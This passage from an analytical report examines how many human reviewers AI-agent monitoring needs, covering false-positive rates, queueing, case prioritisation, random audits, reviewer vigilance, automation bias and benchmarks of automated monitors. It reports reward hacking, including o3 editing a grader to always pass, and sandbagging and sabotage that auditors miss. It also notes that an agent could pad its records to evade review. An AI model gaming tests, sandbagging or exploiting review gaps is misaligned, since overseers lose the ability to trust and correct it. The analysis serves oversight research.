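A precision of 50% therefore requires a false positive rate near 1 in 10,500, about a hundred times lower than in the example. The monitor would then raise 190 alerts a day, which eight people could read.

Reducing a model's anomalies does little to reduce the review work. If the company cut them twelvefold, to about eight a day, and kept the same monitor, it would still need about 417 reviewers. The monitor's precision would fall to 0.08%, so each reviewer could go weeks without seeing a real anomaly.

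### The base-rate argument

This reasoning comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied it to systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting a positive result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson's introductory example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

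Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. With two intrusions a day and about ten records for each, about two records in 100,000 come from intrusions. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at that rate, 58% of its alarms are real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms.

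He also expected the officer to start ignoring alarms even when there was time to investigate them all. This part of the argument is weaker because it rested on studies of operators in power stations and factories, and Axelsson noted that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. His base rates were assumptions, and he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. Several published detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for his scenario, but the best came close to what he required. He thought proving that detectors could never meet this standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

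Axelsson also had to choose what to count as one event, and he chose ten log records. This choice matters for AI monitors too. Suppose a monitor judges each action separately and its errors are independent. It can wrongly flag only about 1 action in 50,000 if it is to flag no more than 1% of harmless runs of 500 actions. If the runs grow to 5,000 actions, the same monitor flags nearly 10% of harmless runs.

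Test results can conceal the problem. If half the trajectories in a test set are anomalous, the monitor in the worked example has a precision of 99%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic, so measures that depend on precision reveal little about performance in deployment. It recommends starting from review capacity and calculating the false positive rate that capacity allows. With 20 reviewers, the illustrative company can read 480 alerts a day. If recall stayed at 95%, the monitor could flag at most about 1 harmless trajectory in 2,600. In practice, raising the alert threshold that far would also reduce recall somewhat.

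Sometimes even the strictest threshold produces too many alerts to review, because many monitors score trajectories on a short scale, such as 1 to 10. If 0.5% of harmless trajectories receive the top score, any threshold that flags anything also flags that 0.5%. The company would have at least 5,000 false alerts a day and would need another way to choose which of the tied trajectories to review.

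One way to address the base-rate problem is to respond to patterns of alerts instead of each alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such policies based on waiting times. In the worked example, an alert multiplies the odds that a trajectory is anomalous by r/f, which is 95. One alert raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.94%, and a second raises it to 47% if the two alerts are independent. However, a monitor that misreads an unusual but permitted command will probably misread it again, and a second monitor built on a similar model may make the same mistake.

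A company may have to narrow down its alerts sharply before people review them. According to Mint, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that roughly 100,000 transcripts are flagged each week and about 50 reach people. At 15 minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take about 830 full-time reviewers, while reading the 50 takes 12.5 hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates that people see between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of all transcripts on the platform. Whether that is enough depends on how many anomalies are in the transcripts that people never see.

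### Queues and bursts

A team with enough hours on average can still fall behind, because alerts arrive at irregular intervals and some take much longer than others. Utilisation, written ρ, is the rate at which alerts arrive divided by the rate at which the team can handle them. The 420 reviewers in the worked example have 2,520 hours a day for 2,523.5 hours of work, so their utilisation is slightly above 100% and their backlog would grow indefinitely.

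For a single reviewer and randomly timed arrivals, *Queue & AI* (2026) breaks the mean wait before a review begins into three factors:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × mean review time.

Here v is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean. A standard assumption is that review times are random with v equal to 1, which means many short reviews and a few long ones. The table compares this pattern with two others, and reviews average 15 minutes in all three.

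| Utilisation | Every review takes 15 minutes | Random review times (v = 1) | 90% take 5 minutes, 10% take 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 95% | 143 minutes | 285 minutes | 713 minutes |

In the standard case, raising utilisation from 80% to 95% increases the reviewer's workload by less than a fifth but lengthens the average wait from one hour to almost five. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. The last column may be closest to AI monitoring, where most alerts can be dismissed quickly but some require reading a very long trajectory.

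Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalated cases as a queue served by several human reviewers. Under the standard assumptions, when ten reviewers share a queue, cases wait an average of about 3 minutes at 80% utilisation and 25 minutes at 95%. But the reviewers must be able to handle one another's cases. If only one person understands a certain kind of case, those cases wait as they would for a single reviewer.

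*SARC* compares the wait for review with the time someone has to undo the agent's action. If that time is one hour, a single reviewer will start too late on about 36% of alerts at 80% utilisation and about 78% at 95% utilisation. When nobody can review an action in time, *SARC* requires the system to treat it as denied. Even a prompt review may not stop the harm quickly. In OpenAI's September 2026 breach, a person opened the alert within minutes, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

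Handling urgent cases first can keep their waits short even when the team is busy. Suppose a single reviewer is at 95% utilisation, with urgent cases taking up 10% of her time. If she always takes a waiting urgent case next, urgent cases wait about 16 minutes on average and the rest wait about 317 minutes. The total amount of work is the same, so the benefit depends entirely on recognising which cases are urgent.

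These formulas assume that alerts arrive independently, but real alerts tend to come in bursts. An update to a common software library might make thousands of agents run an unfamiliar command on the same morning, and a single misbehaving agent may trigger dozens of alerts while it tries different workarounds. If alerts were independent, the number in the worked example would usually stay within about 200 of its daily average, and a team of 430 would rarely fall far behind.

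During a burst, the backlog at the end of each period equals the previous backlog plus new cases, minus the cases that reviewers finish. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses this method to simulate escalations from coding agents, with an arrival rate that rises as unresolved problems accumulate in the software. In the worked example, 430 reviewers can handle 226 extra alerts a day, so a burst of 5,000 would take 22 days to clear. A team of 526, working at 80% utilisation, would clear it in two days. Pistillo and colleagues consider a burst of the same size at Anthropic's rate of about 50 reviews a week. Clearing it would take almost two years even if no other cases arrived, though they acknowledge that the company could probably review faster in an emergency.

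Correlation between alerts can also reduce the work, because a reviewer who recognises that 5,000 alerts have the same harmless cause can dismiss them together. But she may also dismiss a real anomaly that resembles them. When anomalies are correlated, the monitor may miss many at once. A monitor with an average recall of 95% might miss five out of 100 anomalies every day, or it might catch all of them for 19 days and miss all 100 on the twentieth, when the agents do something it cannot detect.

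### Choosing cases within a fixed budget

When reviewers cannot read every flagged case, the company has to choose which ones to review. For each case i, let pᵢ be the probability that it is harmful, sᵢ the harm that a review would prevent if it is, and tᵢ the review time in minutes. With T minutes available, the company wants to choose the cases that make the sum of pᵢsᵢ as large as possible while keeping the sum of tᵢ within T.

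The solution is to rank cases by pᵢsᵢ/tᵢ, the expected harm avoided per minute, and work down the list. If a reviewer moves a minute from a case with a lower ratio to a waiting case with a higher one, she avoids more harm. This assumes that she can divide her time freely between cases. If she must finish each case she starts, the ranking can leave a few minutes unused at the end, which matters little if each case takes little time compared with the budget.

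| Case | Probability of harm | Harm avoided (arbitrary units) | Review time | Expected harm avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible theft of login details | 2% | 1,000 | 60 minutes | 0.33 |
| Possible accidental deletion of jobs | 30% | 10 | 10 minutes | 0.30 |
| Possible cheating on a test | 60% | 2 | 5 minutes | 0.24 |

A queue sorted only by suspicion would put these three cases in the opposite order. Cases arrive throughout the day, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the system has to decide on each one as it comes. The company can set a cutoff for the ratio so that the cases above it fill the available review hours on an ordinary day, and raise the cutoff when a backlog builds up.

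The ranking can be wrong if the monitor misestimates some probabilities more than others. Doubling every probability would not change the order, but if the true probability of theft is 1% instead of 2%, the ratio falls to 0.17 and the case drops from first place to last. Reviewers would need a great deal of data to notice this mistake. In 100 such cases, they would expect to find two thefts at a rate of 2% and one at a rate of 1%, but even at 1% they would find two or more about 26% of the time.

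Unfamiliar harms are a worse problem because the company has no past cases from which to estimate their probability or severity. The monitor may give such a case a low score, as Kezendirane's more capable monitor did with the unfamiliar trick. The case then falls to the bottom of the list and nobody reads it, so the company never gets the evidence that would correct the score.

Dividing by review time also pushes long, complicated cases down the list. If a record takes twice as long to review, its priority halves, so an agent could try to avoid review by padding its record. The company can limit this effect by reserving some reviewer hours for long cases.

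A ranking also doesn't show that the unread cases are safe. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) presents a method for ranking suspected false alarms for people to check. The monitor's original decision stands during the check, and a high rank doesn't prove that an alarm is harmless.

### Why some review must be random

To find what the monitor misses, reviewers also have to read trajectories it did not flag. If they choose these at random, they can generalize their findings to all the traffic they sampled from.

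Suppose reviewers read n random trajectories and find no anomalies. If the true rate were q, the probability of this would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, the anomaly rate is therefore no higher than about 3/n. After 300 clean reviews, the company can say only that the rate is below about 1%. In the worked example, 1% would be 10,000 anomalies a day, a hundred times the true number. Reviewers would have to read 30,000 trajectories without finding an anomaly to bring the bound down to the true rate of 0.01%, but at that rate they would probably find some.

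Measuring how many anomalies the monitor misses is harder. It misses five a day among about 990,000 unflagged trajectories. To establish that misses are no more common than that, reviewers would have to check almost 600,000 unflagged trajectories and find no anomalies. They can pool results from many days to get a larger sample, but only if the agents and their work stay much the same. A random sample can therefore reveal a large failure, such as a common kind of anomaly that the monitor never flags, but it cannot confirm that a rare kind is absent.

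The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every anomaly she reads. If she catches only 60%, it rises from 3/n to 5/n.

Planting anomalies is a way to measure recall with less human review. If a monitor catches all 60 planted cases, its miss rate for cases like those is probably below 5%. Planted cases can only be of kinds that somebody has already thought of, so they cannot replace random review. The company can also sample more heavily from agents with dangerous permissions, as long as it weights the results to correct for this when estimating the overall rate.

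Random review takes up a larger share of the work as monitors improve. Reading 300 random trajectories a day would take 12 or 13 people. That is about 3% of the 420-person team, but more than the eight people needed to read alerts once precision reaches 50%. A company that has just reduced its alert team to eight may find it hard to justify employing 12 or 13 people to read trajectories that raised no alarm.

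### When reviewers have too much to read

The calculations so far assume that a 15-minute review is equally good whatever the workload. The share of anomalies that the whole system catches is the share of traffic it monitors, multiplied by the monitor's recall and the reviewers' recall. If the company monitors all its traffic, the monitor catches 95% of anomalies and reviewers recognise 80% of the anomalies it flags, the company catches 76 of its 100 anomalies. Companies have published little about their reviewers' recall. According to Pistillo and colleagues, outside testers have planted failures to measure what some companies' automated monitors miss, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who receive the alerts.

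If reviewers become less reliable as their workload grows, sending them more cases can make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of cases and then gets steadily worse, down to a minimum. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer catches every anomaly when she reads 50 cases a day, and that each additional case lowers her catch rate for the whole day by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 40%. If 1 case in 10 is anomalous, she catches all five anomalies in 50 cases, but on average only 3.6 of the nine in 90 cases. The simulation does not show how quickly real reviewers decline, because its curve is an assumption.

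Some evidence suggests that reviewers do worse work when they have less time for each case. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites research on patent examiners whose promotions gave them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Changing the alert threshold may also change how hard the remaining cases are. In face recognition, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that stricter settings produced fewer false matches but made the remaining ones harder for people to spot. At the strictest setting, untrained reviewers still detected about 80% of the false matches. An AI monitor could also leave reviewers with harder cases if it removes the obvious ones. Suppose 90% of alerts take five minutes and 10% take 105 minutes, as in the last column of the queueing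 table. A filter that correctly dismisses all the short alerts cuts the number of alerts by 90% but the hours of work by only 30%.

### Is the bottleneck inevitable?

*Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit on human review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time it takes to review each one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. The paper argues that AI-assisted output can grow faster than a company can expand C through hiring, training and better tools. If people remain accountable for reviewing every output, the company will eventually exceed the limit.

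But V is the number of cases that need a person, which can grow more slowly than the number of trajectories. A better monitor flags fewer harmless ones, and a better summary shortens L. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that has largely removed people from routine decisions. An AI agent investigates suspicious business accounts in an average of 175 seconds each, and people review only a subset of accounts where a mistake would be especially damaging. At that speed, about 20 agents running continuously could examine all 10,094 alerts in the worked example. The comparison shows how quickly automated review can run, but not that it would be accurate enough, because judging a business account is a different task from judging an agent's behaviour. The system's developers also still rely on expert judgments to measure its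 accuracy.

If A is the share of trajectories that reach a person, the human workload is N × A × L. Automated review can keep up as long as this workload grows no faster than C. If the number of trajectories, N, doubles each year while L and C stay the same, the company has to halve A each year.

A better monitor can keep the review queue under control for a while by reducing false alarms. Suppose the illustrative company keeps its 420 reviewers, its recall of 95% and its base rate of 1 in 10,000. With ten times as many trajectories, the reviewers can still read every alert if the false positive rate falls about elevenfold. With a hundred times as many, the rate has to fall almost 1,700-fold, because true alerts now take up 94% of the reviewers' time. At about 106 times the original volume, true alerts take up all of their time, and beyond that they cannot keep up even if the monitor raises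 no false alarms.

The prediction of a bottleneck is therefore right if the number of true anomalies that need a person, multiplied by the time each one takes, grows faster than review capacity. The reply is right if anomalies become rarer as fast as use grows, or if automated systems can reliably settle most true cases as well as false ones. The falling rates that Anthropic reports for some known behaviours support the reply, but longer and more complicated trajectories weaken it because they increase L. Better monitors may not resolve the disagreement, because the same advances also make agents more capable, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee.

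A company can also keep within the limit by slowing its agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, and delaying agents, pausing low-priority ones or adding reviewers when the work exceeds it. Slowing agents reduces the company's output instead of weakening review, and the lost output grows as agents get faster. If human review takes up 10% of the time in a process, automating everything else can make the process at most ten times faster, however capable the agents become. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. That figure covers every kind of input, and safety review may be a small part of it, but such long waits give a company a strong reason to remove people from the process whether or not its monitors are ready to replace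 them.

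## Experiments on how well people review

Reviewer hours are only a rough measure of review capacity, because the share of anomalies a reviewer catches depends on how long she has been watching, how rare the anomalies are and what automated output she has already seen. A company can therefore have enough reviewers to read every alert and still miss many of the anomalies in the queue.

### Watching for long periods

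During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In experiments published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer move in regular steps around a clock-like dial and respond whenever it made a double step. About 12 double steps occurred every half hour, and a watch usually lasted two hours, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. In many later experiments, at least half of the decline came within the first 15 minutes.

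Psychologists explain this decline with signal detection theory. Each case gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and she reports a problem when the evidence exceeds her own standard, called the criterion. Harmless cases sometimes look suspicious and real problems sometimes look harmless, so the two overlap. Her sensitivity, d′, measures how well she can tell them apart:

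d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. An observer may catch fewer problems because her criterion has become stricter, because her sensitivity has fallen or because she has stopped looking for part of the time. In this illustration, each cause lowers her recall by the same amount:

| Condition | Problems caught | Harmless cases flagged |
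|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch (d′ = 2) | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 69% | 7% |
| Lower sensitivity (d′ = 1.5) | 69% | 16% |
| Not looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes a long dispute about which cause matters most. Studies from the 1960s and 1970s consistently found that the criterion became stricter during a watch, but only some found that sensitivity fell. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found lower sensitivity in most of them. But the review points out that an observer who stops paying attention for part of the watch can produce similar figures.

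These results apply most directly to live supervision, where a sign of trouble may scroll past while the person is distracted. A finished trajectory stays on the screen, so the reviewer can reread it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay visible. In several experiments with complex displays of 6 to 36 signal sources, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. A company therefore has little reason to assume that people reading transcripts will become less accurate after half an hour, but they may miss problems from the start.

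### Looking for rare anomalies

People also miss things in displays that stay in front of them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people whether pictures made from overlapping, semi-transparent photographs contained a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

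Recall can be much worse for even rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that people adopt a stricter criterion when they expect to find little, which can be a sensible way to avoid mistakes. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 wants to make as few errors as possible, whether misses or false alarms. If half her cases are anomalous, her best criterion catches 84% of them. If 1% are anomalous, her best criterion catches only about 10%, because with a looser one the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra anomalies caught. At that rate, she could dismiss every case unread and still be right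 99% of the time. A company that judges reviewers by their share of correct verdicts therefore encourages them to miss anomalies.

The company presumably cares much more about a miss than a false alarm. If P is the precision of the queue, the reviewer should report a case when the evidence favours an anomaly by at least

(1 − P)/P × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

At a precision of 1%, this ratio is 99 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1 if a miss is 99 times as bad. In the second case, she should use the same criterion as if half the cases were anomalous and the two errors were equally bad, and she would again catch 84% of the anomalies.

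People also give up a search sooner when they rarely find anything. Sometimes they get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and respond before they have finished looking. They can often correct this mistake if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention.

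The low-prevalence effect matters for AI monitoring because alerts are usually false. In the worked example from the previous section, just under 1% of the daily alerts (95 of 10,094) are real. If reviewers missed 30% of these, as people did in the picture experiment, they would catch about 67. If a better monitor raised precision to 50% and reviewers then missed only 7%, they would catch about 88. Better precision could therefore improve reviewers' recall as well as save them time. Making the agents better behaved without improving the monitor could lower recall, because reviewers would see fewer real anomalies.

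But raising overall precision may not help reviewers catch rare kinds of anomaly, because the game's players seemed to respond to how often each kind of item appeared. If half the alerts in a queue were real but nearly all of those were test cheating, a reviewer could still overlook the one stolen password she sees in a year.

Some low-prevalence effect is fairly likely in transcript review. The effect occurs with displays that people can study at their own pace, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that even trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible. Its size in transcript review is much less certain. Someone looking for a tool recognizes it on sight, but a transcript reviewer may have the crucial line in front of her and still need to work out whether the agent had permission. She also gets a monitor's alert, which may direct her to the right line.

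### Showing reviewers an AI's verdict

Alerts often come with a suspicion score or summary, so the reviewer begins with an automated system's judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a judgment without checking it enough. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and described how this bias leads people to overlook problems the system failed to report (errors of omission) or follow its incorrect advice (errors of commission). They found automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. In a related problem, people monitored a seemingly reliable system too little when other tasks competed for their attention.

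Whether the verdict helps depends on how often it is right and how strongly it influences the reviewer. Suppose she judges 80% of cases correctly on her own. A correct verdict from an AI monitor raises this to 95%, and an incorrect one lowers it to 40%. If the monitor is right in a share a of cases, her accuracy with its help is

0.95a + 0.40(1 − a).

This exceeds 80% when the monitor is right more than about 73% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, she reaches 89.5%, which is better than she would do alone but slightly worse than the monitor alone.

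*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to improve. A company employs human reviewers largely to catch the monitor's mistakes, and in the illustration, seeing the monitor's verdict halves the reviewer's accuracy on cases the monitor gets wrong. Highlighting relevant evidence without giving a verdict may be safer, though the reviewer might then neglect the rest of the record.

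### People overseeing AI agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people reviewing work they had requested themselves. Thirty-six participants each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it contained a defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before accepting the result.

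Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asked reviewers to escalate only the cases they felt unsure about would probably miss most errors of this kind.

Participants had usually done some checking beyond the supplied tests. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

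| Stage | Cases that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest loss came when people ran generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

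Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those who found it also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured reviewers' effort by clicks and keystrokes might therefore penalise its most careful reviewers.

Experience with Python appeared to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They checked about as often as before and their confidence barely changed, but more of them recognised the defect.

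The experiment could understate or overstate how well professional monitors would perform. The participants were not dedicated reviewers, and at least one said the tasks felt unimportant. But the code was short, and two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than in a typical alert queue. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

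*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that output review cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they run. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked records of agents' steps also missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The display could still let each reviewer handle more cases at the same accuracy, but the added confidence is a drawback if it makes reviewers less likely to ask for a second opinion.

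In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 25 auditors could tell sound research from corrupted research. Even with 90 minutes per record, the auditors did only slightly better than chance. Their AUROC (another name for AUC) was 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for declining vigilance. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to pay closer attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, though they took up roughly a tenth of the working time.

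Rotating people between duties might give a similar break without losing those hours. But the experiments mostly tested rest and interruptions, so the case for rotation is indirect. It is also weaker for people who read finished records, because their performance may not decline over a session.

Rotation could have another benefit if some shifts involved reading confirmed anomalies. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who practised with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who practised with rare ones, even when signals in those tests were rare. A new reviewer might therefore learn more from a month reading an archive of real incidents than from a month on the ordinary queue.

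### Planted test cases

Planting known anomalies in the queue makes real ones seem less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this reduced the low-prevalence effect, but calls the effect stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier. Making people respond more slowly did not improve detection, and neither did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved it. They also produced more false alarms, as would happen if people had become more willing to report a target.

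Planting enough cases to change what reviewers expect can be expensive. The company in the worked example would need to plant about 1,000 anomalies a day to raise anomalies from 1% to 10% of the queue, and employ about 42 more reviewers to read them. Reaching 50% would take about 9,900 planted cases and nearly double the team. Concentrating the planted cases in short practice sessions, like the bursts in the experiment, would cost much less.

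Measuring recall takes far fewer planted cases. If reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted cases, their true recall for cases of that kind is probably between 68% and 88%. The planted cases have to look like ordinary alerts, because reviewers who learn to recognise them will score well without getting better at finding real anomalies.

### Independent double review

A second reviewer catches some of what the first one missed. If each misses 30% of anomalies and their mistakes are independent, 9% will get past both. For their mistakes to be independent, the reviewers must judge separately, but the pairs in the earlier experiment searched together. In breast screening, where a second reading is an established safeguard, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

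In practice, reviewers' mistakes are only partly independent. *Errors in visual search* found that people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a good chance of catching them, but were more likely to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. If one reviewer misses 30% of all anomalies, and 20% of all anomalies are ones that no reviewer on the team would recognise, a second reading would reduce the miss rate only to about 21%. A second reviewer with different expertise might help more than another generalist. In the same study, drawing attention to the hard-to-see targets somewhat reduced repeated misses, which offers some support for highlighting evidence in a transcript.

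Double review also uses time that reviewers could spend on unread alerts. If each reviewer catches 70% of anomalies and their mistakes are independent, a second reading raises the chance of catching an anomaly by only 21 percentage points. If both readings take equally long, the second is worthwhile only when the expected harm from the case is more than about 3.3 times that from the next unread case. Double review makes sense for a few dangerous cases, but using it for every alert would make a team with too few reviewers less effective.

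### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

To limit automation bias, a company can make the reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this method and two similar ones in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). As a group, these methods reduced people's reliance on incorrect AI advice more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that chose its review software by staff satisfaction might reject the most effective version.

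The method is harder to apply to alerts, because a reviewer who sees only flagged cases knows that the monitor found each one suspicious. The company could hide which cases were flagged by mixing in the randomly chosen, unflagged records that it needs to review anyway. It would also have to withhold the monitor's summary at first, and reading a long trajectory without one takes more time. As with double review, the extra time is easiest to justify for cases where a wrong dismissal would do serious harm.

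None of these experiments measures how much a professional reviewer's recall falls as her queue of long transcripts grows, but companies could measure this themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends establishing the correct verdicts on past cases with ample time and resources, then comparing them with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. A company that repeated this test at several workloads could replace the decline assumed in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a measured one.

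## Tests of automated filtering and triage

People miss many anomalies even when they have time to read, so a company may gain little by sending them more cases. It can instead let automated systems decide which cases people see and what they see of each one. Researchers tested several such methods in 2025 and 2026. Most of the tests measured how many anomalies a method caught or how much computing it needed. Very few measured hours of human work, so the number of false alarms is usually the best available indicator of how much reviewer time a method would save.

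### Scoring whole records

In the simplest method, a monitor receives the full trajectory and a description of the misbehaviour and returns a suspicion score. Every case above a threshold goes to a person. METR (2025) tested this on MALT, a collection of agent runs that people had labelled for reward hacking and for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless runs, the best monitors caught about 80% to 90% of the misbehaving ones. METR considered such monitors useful where people can check some false alarms, but saw considerable room for improvement where very few are acceptable.

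Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer monitors, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false positive rate, the strongest monitor caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one of the easier cases, OpenAI's o3 had to solve a programming problem, found that it shared a software library with the grader, and edited the scoring function so that it would always pass. Every monitor flagged this. The monitors missed some subtler cases, and the more real problems Hall and Thompson tried to catch, the more false alarms they had to review.

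News coverage, such as OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, emphasised the burden that false alarms place on reviewers. Hall and Thompson doubt that the monitors they tested can feasibly catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but find them extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

Estimating how common misbehaviour is takes much less human work. If a monitor with recall r and false positive rate f flags a share F of all runs, the base rate is

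b = (F − f) / (r − f).

If people have already measured a monitor's recall and false positive rate on a labelled sample, they can estimate the base rate of anomalies from the share of runs it flags, without reading the alerts. For example, if recall is 95%, the false positive rate is 5% and the monitor flags 6.8% of runs, the base rate is 2%. The estimate is fragile when anomalies are rare. If the false positive rate is really 6%, the same share of flagged runs implies a base rate of only 0.9%.

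Finding the individual cases would take far more reviewers. At a false positive rate of 5%, the company in the worked example would get about 50,000 false alerts a day and need almost 2,100 reviewers. The result for sandbagging is less certain than for reward hacking, because the sandbagging cases were mostly artificial. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from its reasoning text.

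Training a monitor to detect anomalies helps somewhat. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, reports an average AUROC of 0.859 for a monitor that was only prompted and 0.895 after further training. However, AUROC covers all thresholds, and a company with few reviewers can use only the strictest ones. Two monitors with the same AUROC may differ greatly in how much they catch when they can flag only 1 in 1,000 harmless runs.

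*RH-Detect* also asks for a probability from 0 to 100, which in principle separates cases more finely than a ten-point scale. This helps only if the monitor uses the whole range. In *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases*, a test of AI auditors on machine learning code, the models often did not follow instructions to give less extreme probabilities.

### Staged filtering

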